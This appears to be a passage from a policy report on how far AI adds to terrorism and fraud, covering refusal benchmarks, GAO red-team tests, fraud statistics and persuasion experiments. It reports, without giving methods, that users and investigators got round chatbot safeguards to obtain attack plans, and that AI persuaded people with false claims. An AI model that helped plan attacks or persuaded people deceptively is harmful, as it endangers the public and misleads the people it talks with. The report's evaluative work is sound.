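The number of deaths linked to AI doesn't show whether AI makes terrorist plots deadlier unless researchers also look at plots that didn't involve AI. In a hypothetical set of 100 plots, 20 involve a chatbot and 80 do not. If a quarter of each group ends in a deadly attack, the chatbot has made no visible difference. A database of AI-related cases would still contain five deadly attacks, and everyone who died in them would count as a death linked to AI.

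A rising count of plots involving AI can also mislead. EconoTimes reports that almost a third of terrorism suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20. If teenagers ask chatbots everyday questions, teenage suspects will probably ask them about attacks too. The share of plots involving AI would then rise with everyday use, even if plots became no more frequent or dangerous.

The count also depends on how cases come to light. A suspect who has used a chatbot leaves a record that may help police discover and prove the plot, so plotters who use AI may be more likely to appear in a database. But a plotter who ran a model privately may leave no record with any company, and police will miss AI use if they do not look for it. Hadley calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator" because they reflect what people did months or years earlier.

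Police could improve the evidence on terrorists' use of AI with fairly little effort by recording, for every plot, whether they looked for AI use and what they found. Records of plots where they looked and found none would be the most useful, since hardly anyone publishes those now.

### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

The most detailed account of AI use by an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival main factions, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Her report came out in July 2026. Such interviews are hard to get. Juelich said in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that they took a lot of trust-building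 even though she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what the former members told her. Both factions had set up specialist AI units that put questions to commercial chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, had come to train selected people. Members of one faction described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The groups used AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. Trained users could often get round a chatbot's refusals.

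Interviews like these can establish that a group uses AI and how it organises that use. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, and they had no obvious reason to invent the same specialist units. Some details, such as paid subscriptions, could in principle be checked against the companies' records. Juelich's finding also contradicts what many specialists expected. Glazzard and colleagues had cited an unpublished paper by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who thought that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had little operational need for it. Glazzard and colleagues themselves thought jihadists might distrust algorithms on religious grounds, but a former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI."

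Evidence that one group uses AI for operations is enough to refute a claim that jihadists do not, but it does not show how many other groups do. The 27 interviewees had also left the movement and agreed to talk, so they may not be typical even of Boko Haram's members.

Fighters' own accounts are much weaker evidence that AI made the group more capable. One former fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and said it had learned from AI that sending 20 was sometimes better. But commanders might have drawn that lesson from the losses alone. The foreign trainers could also have improved the group's attacks directly while teaching it to use AI, since Juelich notes that weapons skills and tactics have long spread between armed groups by the same routes. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the AI tools themselves, so they must have relied partly on their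 commanders to know where an idea came from.

According to HSToday, Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. This matters because readers can easily draw that conclusion from the interviews themselves. Comparing attacks before and after the training, or trained units with untrained ones, might provide better evidence. Either comparison would need reliable records of the war, which are scarce.

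The group's known use of AI is for conventional weapons, but in the interviews some former members were open to weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Their openness is far from evidence of a plan, but it is a reason not to assume that ties to local communities will always restrain a group like this one.

### How often chatbots agree to help

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, published on 1 July 2026, tests AI models rather than studying attackers. The organisation's staff put almost 2,500 requests, based on real terrorist activity, to 27 models. Each request was a single question in English with no follow-up. The models refused fully in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. That is roughly three-quarters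 of the responses that were not full refusals.

Refusals varied with the subject and the user's stated purpose. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but far fewer about some other weapons. When the testers changed the stated purpose but not the technical content, compliance ranged from 17% to 42%. A single average therefore depends heavily on which requests the testers chose. Two of the 27 models were altered versions of open models with their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The organisation regards its overall result as a minimum because the tests covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse and the testers did not press models that refused.

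News reports and later studies give several different failure rates, mostly because they count different things. The German broadcaster DW put the July result at 32% of more than 2,300 requests, which is close to the organisation's own figure. ICCT mistakenly described it as a third of the *models*. It was a third of the responses, and a model can help with some requests and refuse others.

In October the organisation released a larger round of tests, in which three in five of more than 130 models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. A model that refused 99.5% of requests about such subjects would have a 63% chance of failing the first condition if it received 200 of them. Failing a model for one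 answer is reasonable when that answer could do great harm, but it makes "three in five failed" sound like a much higher rate of assistance than it is.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN ran a separate test. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots about violent attacks, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026).

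| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Responses with usable help, across 27 models | About a third |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Models that failed a strict standard, out of more than 130 | Three in five |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, March 2026 | Chatbots that helped in more than half of their responses | Eight of ten |

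### Willingness and uplift

All three tests mainly measure willingness, or whether a model will answer. Like capability, willingness is different from uplift, which also depends on what the person could have done without the model. For example, a model that repeats a school textbook on request is willing but gives almost no uplift. Uplift can be large even when a model refuses 99 requests, if it then solves the one problem a bomb-maker has left.

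Tech Against Terrorism tries to close part of this gap. Hadley explains that for each request, its testers use software to run equivalent web searches, collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and grade the difference between that and the model's answer. For CBRN subjects, the testers must also judge accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. On this measure, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information. Comparing answers with search results is better than counting refusals, and it responds more directly than most tests to the objection that everything is on the internet anyway.

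The benchmark still compares one document with another, and no person tried to use the answers, so it cannot show whether a beginner would understand them, trust the right ones or manage the practical work. The comparison with a competent searcher could also understate or overstate how much a chatbot helps. A frightened teenager may search badly and gain more from a chatbot than the benchmark suggests, while an experienced bomb-maker may gain nothing.

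In the United States, GAO investigators posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Each chatbot produced information for a feasible attack, either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid. The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every case, but the investigators bypassed them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It released its findings on 18 November.

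GAO said that the information was not new but that the chatbots had turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". The firmest way to test this claimed uplift would be to give the same task to another team without AI. The time saving may be real, but GAO's investigators were professionals, and they did not have to obtain the materials or carry out a plan, the stages at which many real plots fail.

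Governments have mostly left such tests to others. Hadley complains that the American testing agreements with AI developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, on the assumption that terrorism falls within one of these areas. A plot involving knives, guns or an ordinary bomb falls outside all three. If the agencies that test models for national security never ask about conventional attacks, they will have no results to compare with most of the plots police find.

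### Gradual change or a major attack

Experts disagree about whether AI is more likely to make terrorism gradually easier or to enable a single disaster. Subrahmanian (2026) takes the first view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), arguing that AI will lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning but will not transform terrorism overnight. Subrahmanian also argues that AI will strengthen counter-terrorism tools, creating new risks of excessive surveillance.

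Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to find out why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. According to the paper, leading AI developers and government testers now treat such an attack as a credible concern. Juelich is one of its four authors, so the paper and the Boko Haram interviews are not entirely independent sources.

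In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The warning came in a report to President Biden that his order of October 2023 had required. No one had yet run a large laboratory trial with beginners, so the report is now useful mainly as a record of what officials feared at the time.

The two views are compatible, because "credible" does not mean likely. Suppose that AI adds six ordinary attacks a year to a region's total, each killing two people on average, for 12 more deaths a year. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That adds 20 expected deaths a year, more than the ordinary attacks do, even though most people would never see the larger attack in their lifetime. Subrahmanian could therefore be right about nearly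 every year even if the Belfer Center is right about where most of the danger lies. Evidence might eventually reveal the six extra attacks, but nobody can check the 3 in 1,000 estimate.

Glazzard and colleagues think that this kind of reasoning has a poor record. Fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but researchers still cannot confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. When officials spend time and money on a hypothetical catastrophe, they have less of both for preventing those attacks.

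This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a weaker guide to what will happen. Past warnings concerned different technologies, and AI might reduce several of the obstacles that made them wrong, such as the shortage of people with the right skills. Even Broekaret and Clarke, who set out to give a sober account of Islamic State's use of AI, warn counter-terrorism agencies not to overlook "Black Swan" events, which are rare, very damaging and hard to foresee. Hadley agrees with nearly all of Glazzard and colleagues' reasoning about terrorists' preference for cheap, simple tools, but thinks that an open model without safeguards is now such a tool. He also shares their impatience with spending on remote catastrophes.

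The Belfer paper ends with nine predictions that it describes as falsifiable. That is welcome, because many warnings in this field could never be contradicted by events. But the predictions concern how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen, so they can be tested only after such an attack, and ten years without one would not count against them. Some would then be easier to score than others, since investigators can usually establish what weapon an attacker used but may struggle to prove which model helped, as with cyberattacks. A claim that a particular company's mistake had made the attack possible would require the same difficult judgement about causes as the twelve plots in the ICCT study. Somebody would also have to decide in advance what makes an attack "major" and how much help makes it "AI-enabled".

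An agency could test forecasts about earlier signs sooner. It might predict how many plots in a given year will involve a chatbot, or what share of them will get as far as obtaining materials, and publish the result whether or not the prediction was right.

### The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act

A bill before the US Congress would require the government to assess this threat regularly. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on counter-terrorism, introduced it in February 2025. U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), as approved by the House committee, calls foreign terrorist organisations' use of generative AI a national security threat whose challenges "are not well understood".

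The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to send Congress an assessment within a year of the bill becoming law, and then every year for five years. The Secretary would consult the Director of National Intelligence. Each assessment would analyse incidents from the previous calendar year and recommend countermeasures. It would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the department would publish the unclassified part online. Officials would brief the relevant committees within 30 days. The FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to share what they knew, and the department would exchange information with fusion centres, where state and local police pool intelligence.

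A yearly public count would improve on the existing ones, which come from research institutes and charities that use different definitions and have no access to secret files. But the bill requires an analysis only of incidents in which terrorists use AI to spread their message, radicalise and recruit, or to develop or deploy CBRN weapons. It does not mention planning an attack or making a conventional bomb, which are the uses that appear in the plots from Europe and North America and in Juelich's interviews. The department could include these uses in its wider assessment of the threat, but the law would not require it to.

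The bill also does not require an estimate of likelihood or a comparison with what terrorists could do without AI. GAO found that almost all of the AI risk assessments federal agencies wrote in 2024 lacked an estimate of likelihood. An annual list of incidents would have the same weakness, and in a year without CBRN incidents it would contain very little about the danger that worries officials most. Congress could fix much of this by adding operational use to the required contents and asking for a probability, a level of confidence and a stated baseline.

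The House passed the bill by voice vote in November 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate bill with the same name and purpose, U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), on 11 June 2026. It went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, the last step on its public record. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation unless both chambers agree on a text before early January 2027.

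## Separating the fraud AI adds from fraud that would have happened anyway

Fraud is far more common than terrorism, so officials who study it have plenty of cases to learn from. Individuals in England and Wales suffer about 4 million frauds a year, according to the survey estimate in the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). But officials lack a reliable record of which fraudsters used AI, and even a perfect record would not show how much of the fraud happened because of AI.

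### Why fraud counts as a security matter

Britain reclassified fraud as a national security threat in February 2023, as RUSI, a defence think tank, noted that year. The Home Office justifies this partly by the scale of fraud, which makes up 45% of the crime measured by the Crime Survey for England and Wales and had an economic and social cost there of at least £14.4 billion in 2023–24. It also argues that organised crime groups reinvest the proceeds in more sophisticated operations, and that the proceeds "sometimes" fund terrorism or the activities of hostile states, though "sometimes" does not specify how often or how much.

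American officials put more weight on foreign scam centres. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), organised criminals based in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025. The White House has issued an executive order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres, but fraud is not among the examples of national security risks that the American government's testing centre is supposed to concentrate on.

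Critics could reasonably object that calling fraud a national security threat stretches the term. National security usually means protecting the state or large numbers of lives, and most frauds are small, such as the sale of a fake concert ticket. About a quarter of the frauds in the British survey cost the victim nothing, and only 3% of the rest cost £10,000 or more. If a large total cost were enough, road accidents would also qualify, and a government that calls every expensive problem a security threat can no longer use the term to set priorities.

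The label does have practical effects. Britain's new Online Crime Centre brings GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Cyber Force together with police, banks and phone companies, and those agencies can pursue gangs abroad that a local police force has little hope of reaching. The label seems to fit a compound where a crime syndicate holds hundreds of workers much better than fraud in general. This matters for assessing AI because the published totals combine fraud by syndicates with fraud by everyone else.

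### Losses that involve AI and losses that AI caused

Suppose a country loses £1,000 million to fraud in a year and that 40% of the losses, or £400 million, involve AI. A newspaper would probably report that AI fraud cost the country £400 million. But if three quarters of those losses would have occurred anyway, because the fraudsters would have written the same messages by hand, AI added only £100 million. The calculation is:

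AI's addition = total losses × share involving AI × share of those that would not otherwise have occurred

or £1,000 million × 0.4 × 0.25. A single loss can fall partly on each side. If a victim would have lost £5,000 to a human fraudster and loses £8,000 to one with a chatbot, AI added £3,000.

The £100 million estimate rests on the assumption that fraudsters' use of AI leaves all other fraud unchanged, which may not be true. Some fraudsters will give up an older kind of fraud for one that uses AI, and the losses the older fraud would have caused disappear from the total. Others will use the time AI saves them to make more phone calls, causing extra losses in cases with no trace of AI. Many frauds also go unreported, and AI may be more or less common in those than in reported ones. Each row below changes the original example in one way.

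| Change to the example | What AI really added |
|---|---|
| None | £100m |
| Fraudsters gave up other frauds worth £30m to work on ones using AI | £70m |
| Fraudsters used the time they saved to steal another £60m by phone | £160m |
| Victims lost another £1,000m without reporting it, and 10% of that involved AI | £125m |
| Victims lost another £1,000m without reporting it, and 70% of that involved AI | £275m |

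An official who knew about the unreported £1,000 million but not how much of it involved AI might double the first estimate to £200 million. That figure would be much too high if AI was involved in 10% of the unreported losses and much too low if it was involved in 70%.

The recorded figure also depends on how often victims notice that AI was used. If they recognise it in a tenth of the cases that involve it, the police will record £40 million, less than half of what AI added. If they recognise it in half of those cases, the police will record £200 million, twice what AI added. A recorded figure can therefore understate how much fraudsters use AI and still overstate how much fraud AI added. The two errors could cancel out, but nobody would know whether they had.

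### What the American figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. For the first time, it labelled some complaints "AI Related". These 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses. The label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the $893 million is not a measure of what AI fraud cost Americans, though news reports can easily present it that way.

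That definition can both undercount and overcount AI fraud. It misses every victim who chatted for weeks with a language model and never suspected it. It also includes people who only mention AI, such as someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI, even if the fraudster never used any. The label also covers some complaints that are not about fraud, including 763 of harassment or stalking and 95 of threats of violence.

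Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses and more than $8 billion of losses overall. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. This may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because losses from scams that did not use AI would also be part of the gap.

It is also tempting to compare average losses. AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the average for all complaints, which might suggest that AI makes fraudsters more effective. Most of the difference disappears when one compares like with like:

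| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Technical or customer support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $40,100 | $30,400 |

In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a business email account to divert a payment. Only 135 of these complaints mentioned AI, so a few large losses could explain their high average. Across all types of crime, the average loss in AI-related complaints is high mainly because so many of them concern investment scams, which cost victims a lot with or without AI. These comparisons need some caution because the breakdown by type of crime accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints and about $799 million of the losses, although every complaint is supposed to have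 exactly one type.

### What the British figures count

In Britain, the national reporting service, Report Fraud, counts cases in which victims identified AI as a factor. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, found 193 such reports in the financial year 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26. Losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest category, and victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which a trusted public figure appeared to endorse a scheme. Some victims believed criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks.

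Part of the fivefold rise in a year is probably real. But the public also heard much more about deepfakes during that year, so victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. The reporting service also changed when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, two thirds of the way through the second year. A new form or new questions can change what people mention.

Victims linked only about 0.05% of fraud losses in 2024–25 to AI, out of a total that Report Fraud (2026) puts at £2.6 billion. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) puts reported losses to investment fraud alone at £879.8 million. Even if all of the £9.6 million had been lost to investment fraud, it would be only about 1% of those losses, compared with 7% in the American figures.

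The American and British figures for fraud involving AI probably differ because the two police forces count different things. An American complaint needs only to mention AI, while a British victim has to name it as a factor. This is more likely than fraudsters using AI several times as much against Americans as against the British, since both governments describe the same kind of scam compounds in Southeast Asia as a major source of fraud. Neither figure measures how often criminals use AI, and for now both are most useful as a record of what victims notice.

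### Trends and forecasts

Because the labels are so weak, a forecaster might instead check whether total losses have risen since AI became widely available. The FBI has published these totals for every year since 2020.

| Year | Reported losses | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | – |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | 33% |
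| 2025 | $20.9bn | 26% |

In percentage terms, reported losses grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in any year since, though in dollars they have grown slightly faster since the release. The earlier rise shows that reported losses could double in two years without ChatGPT, so anyone who attributes the recent growth to AI has to explain why losses would otherwise have stopped growing. AI may still have had an effect, because the earlier rise may have had causes that have since faded, such as the pandemic.

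Forecasts of "AI fraud" can go wrong by counting fraud that would have happened without AI. If losses keep rising by 26% a year, they will reach about $42 billion in 2028. A careless forecaster could call all of that AI-enabled, on the grounds that most fraudsters will be using AI by then. In 2025, 4% of losses carried the FBI's AI label, and applying that share to the 2028 total gives a forecast of $1.8 billion. If three quarters of that would have been lost anyway, AI would add $450 million, or about a ninetieth of the $42 billion. All three forecasts use the same data and growth rate. The second and third also assume that the AI-related share will stay constant, which nobody can check yet because the FBI has measured it only once.

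Estimates of how much fraud AI adds also depend on the total used for all fraud. Victims reported losses of £2.6 billion in Britain, while the Home Office estimates £14.4 billion for England and Wales. A National Crime Agency estimate, quoted by RUSI in 2023, is that losses may be as high as £190 billion a year, including £40 billion in the public sector. Ten per cent of these totals would be £260 million, £1.4 billion and £19 billion respectively. Before using any forecast of AI fraud, a minister should ask which total it is based on, whether it covers all fraud or only fraud involving AI, and how much fraud it was assumed would have happened without AI.

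### What fraudsters do with AI

Criminals know more about their use of AI than their victims do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) drew mainly on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. The operations ran "romance-baiting" scams, in which a worker befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks before steering them to a fake investment site. The interviewers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish and translate messages and draft replies.

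If those 34 are typical, nearly all the money such compounds take now "involves AI". But the compounds were already stealing billions with scripts and forced labour before they used AI, so they might have stolen most of this money anyway. AI probably adds most through translation, because a worker who can now write good Portuguese can reach victims they couldn't reach before.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a scam operation in Myanmar, with about 300 people, and found that 87% of them did the early work of contacting strangers and building trust. Most of that work is scripted text, which AI could take over. In 2025, insiders said they had not seen AI run a whole scam, mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. The price of running a model tends to fall, however. If the syndicates switch, the first effect could be fewer trafficked workers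 and the same losses. Victims would lose more only if the syndicates used the savings to approach more people, or if the models were more effective than the workers.

The same insiders said that senior staff always handle the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the underground forum Dread, found a similar pattern. It divides fraud into six stages and counts only 8 AI-related events, out of more than 1,000, in the two stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. AI first came up at those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the talk about AI concerned tools and skills, and forum members now treat it as routine. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to behaviour, since people may discuss what is new to them and say nothing about what works.

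*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which draws on several large collections of data from the criminal underground, calls the reality of criminal AI use "prosaic". It finds that criminals have begun using AI in existing high-volume, low-profit schemes, but that only those who were already skilled use AI coding tools effectively. It also raises the possibility that AI's largest effect will come through the job market, if laid-off software developers turn to fraud and cybercrime. AI would then have caused losses even though no fraudster used it, and a label for AI use on complaint forms would not count those losses.

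### Experiments on phishing

Experiments can provide the comparison that crime records lack, but they usually have to replace the crime with something harmless. In phishing, a fraudster sends a message that appears to come from somebody trustworthy, and "spear phishing" tailors the message to one person. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a study of AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts. One group of participants rated these emails, and another group with similar knowledge of phishing rated examples from the APWG, an anti-phishing industry group. The AI-written emails scored higher for realism on average, 4.17 against 3.77, and participants were less suspicious of emails that were more personal or came from a more credible sender.

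This suggests that AI can write a convincing tailored email. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because a patient human who had read the same posts could have tailored an email too. AI's main effect is probably to reduce the time each email takes. A fraudster who has to spend an hour researching each target will do it only for people like company directors, but could do it for everybody if it took a few seconds.

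*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tests how much personal detail matters by giving an AI model four increasing amounts of information about the recipient's workplace. Participants knew that the messages were simulated and said whether they would open the link. These stated intentions are useful for comparing messages but are a poor basis for estimating losses. At work, people read email in a hurry among dozens of genuine messages, which could make them more careless than in a survey. A real message also has to get past the spam filter, and a click may not lead to a payment.

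### Experiments on trust and giving

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building part of a romance scam. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human and an AI system, believing both were people. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

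With only 22 people in the study, those percentages represent about ten people and four. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who lacked a scammer's months of practice and did not face violence for missing a quota. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. The study is good evidence that an AI can keep up a week-long friendship by text without most people backing away, which was not obvious beforehand, but the difference between 46% and 18% is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

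*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study first released in June, reports four experiments run with funding from the AI Security Institute. In the last one, 2,888 people had a short text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years, some talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and some had a conversation about an unrelated topic. Compared with the last group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

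The earlier experiments, on political opinions, help explain why AI was persuasive. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, whereas elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing which partners had made false claims.

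For fraud, the finding about false claims is probably the most worrying, since a fraudster has no reason to stick to the truth. The finding about speed is more reassuring for romance scams than for fake customer service chats, which can send long, instant answers without arousing suspicion. A romance scammer who does the same will not seem human for long, and one who slows the AI down may lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, though the scammer would still save on wages.

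The donation experiment does not show that AI would be three times as good at stealing. The charity was real and familiar, participants had just been given the pound, and the researchers were paying them to stay in the conversation. A fraudster has to find people willing to talk, win their trust from scratch and get a much larger payment past the bank's checks. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. That matters little for a scam that takes one payment, but a scam that relies on repeated payments would have to keep the conversation going, as romance scammers already do.

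### Testing models for criminal misuse

Britain's AI Security Institute studies the same problem with a focus on the models. It maps the stages of a crime, tests models, searches usage data and asks experts to play the criminal. It is most concerned about models' ability to generate realistic audio, video and images, plan a scheme with the help of web searches, and act for long periods without supervision. It has also planned tests of consumer apps built on AI models, such as photo editors, because a fraudster may never use the underlying model directly. Some models are now small enough to run on a phone, where no company can monitor how people use them.

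Each method could supply part of the sum in the invented example. Modelling the stages of a romance scam would draw attention to the months of text messages that occupy most of the workforce. Tests of cloned voices could show whether a bank's telephone checks still work. Sessions with experts can reveal uses that nobody had listed, and the institute feeds what it learns into its automated tests.

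Fraud is unusually hard to detect in usage data, even though they seem to be the most direct evidence. A request to translate a friendly message or make it sound more upper-class looks innocent. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. Counting suspicious requests will therefore tend to miss the patient, expensive scams and catch the clumsy ones. None of the four methods counts victims, so the institute's results need to be linked to police data.

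In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a way to separate the fraud AI adds from fraud that would have happened anyway. Its researchers spent four months interviewing officials, police and companies in Britain and Europe. They concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. Interviews can show what police are seeing, but they cannot establish how fast criminals' use of AI is growing.

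The researchers proposed an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency to log criminals' use of AI across the country. They also called for a working group at Europol and for police intelligence to regularly inform how AI models are tested. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* adds that the taskforce would keep a central database of the AI tools criminals misuse.

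The government has since set up the Online Crime Centre, which has a wider purpose and deals with all kinds of online fraud and common cybercrime. The Home Office planned to open it in April 2026 with £31 million, and ministers did not present it as a response to the Turing proposals. It will later join up with the new National Police Service, according to *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud*. The AI Security Institute already takes advice from the government's serious crime specialists, which partly meets the proposal on testing.

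The centre would be well placed to estimate what share of reported frauds involve AI, a figure nobody has. Investigators could take a random sample of 1,000 reported frauds a year and examine the messages, calls and accounts for signs of AI, whether or not the victim had noticed any. If they found signs in 400, the true share would probably lie between 37% and 43%, not counting cases where AI left no trace. It is harder to find out how many of those frauds would have happened without AI, but police who raid a scam compound sometimes seize its records. Comparing what each worker brought in before and after the compound adopted ChatGPT would provide rough evidence, though better evidence than any complaint form can.

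## From assessment to decision

Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, because an assessment does not settle that. For example, if investigators sampled reported frauds and found signs of AI in 40% of them, ministers would still not know whether to restrict AI models, make banks delay large payments or do nothing.

### Thresholds as triggers

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a government or company has said it will act. Stelling and colleagues recommend that AI companies write thresholds in pairs, as "if-then" rules. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, then its safeguards must block a certain share of harmful requests. A company that cannot make the safeguards work that well should pause development or release. The company should base both numbers on its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and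 a severity.

The companies reviewed were as vague about risk tolerance as about uplift. Most also left themselves free to ignore their own triggers by writing that they "may consider" a step such as a pause.

Legislators can define severity exactly without saying how probable a harm must be. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). One official could consider a 1 in 10,000 chance material, while another might require 1 in 100.

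### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Officials may restrict a model that would have done no serious harm (a false alarm) or fail to restrict one that later does (a miss). Lowering the threshold for restriction reduces misses but increases false alarms. Officials cannot determine the right threshold from test results, because it depends on how bad the consequences of each mistake would be.

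In an invented example, a new model might let criminals bring down a country's payment system, causing £50 billion of damage. Keeping the model off the market for a year would prevent this but cost businesses and their customers £400 million.

| Chance of the attack that year | Expected damage without the restriction | Cost of the restriction | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £1,000m | £400m | Restrict |
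| 0.2% | £100m | £400m | Do not restrict |

Restricting and not restricting have the same expected cost when the chance of an attack is 0.8%, which is £400 million divided by £50 billion. At 2% the restriction is well worth its cost, even though in 98 out of 100 such cases there would have been no attack without it. An assessment in words might not help the minister choose, because "remote chance" covers both figures.

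If half of the attackers could use another model, the restriction would prevent only half of the expected damage, and the break-even chance would rise to 1.6%. But a minister might think that a collapse of the payment system would do damage that can't be fully measured in money, and restrict the model even if the chance were only 0.2%. That is a judgement about values, on which a risk assessor has no special authority.

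The decision also depends on who makes it. If the developer bore the whole cost of the restriction but had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its break-even point would be 8%. At 2%, it would release the model even if it were acting in good faith. This is one reason to make developers liable for the damage their models cause.

Officials often won't know whether the chance is 2% or 0.2%. If they think the two are equally likely, the average is 1.1%, so they should restrict the model, at a cost of £400 million. But if a short delay costing £20 million would let testers find out which figure is right, officials would have an even chance of restricting the model for £400 million or releasing it with £100 million of expected damage. Including the delay, the average cost would be £270 million, compared with £400 million for restricting the model immediately. A temporary restriction can make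 sense even when a permanent one would not, as long as officials use the time to test.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about new AI models is usually inconclusive, so the burden will decide many cases. If developers need approval before release, as drug companies do, they must show that a model is safe enough, and a model with ambiguous test results stays off the market. That model would go on sale if the government instead had to show that it was dangerous.

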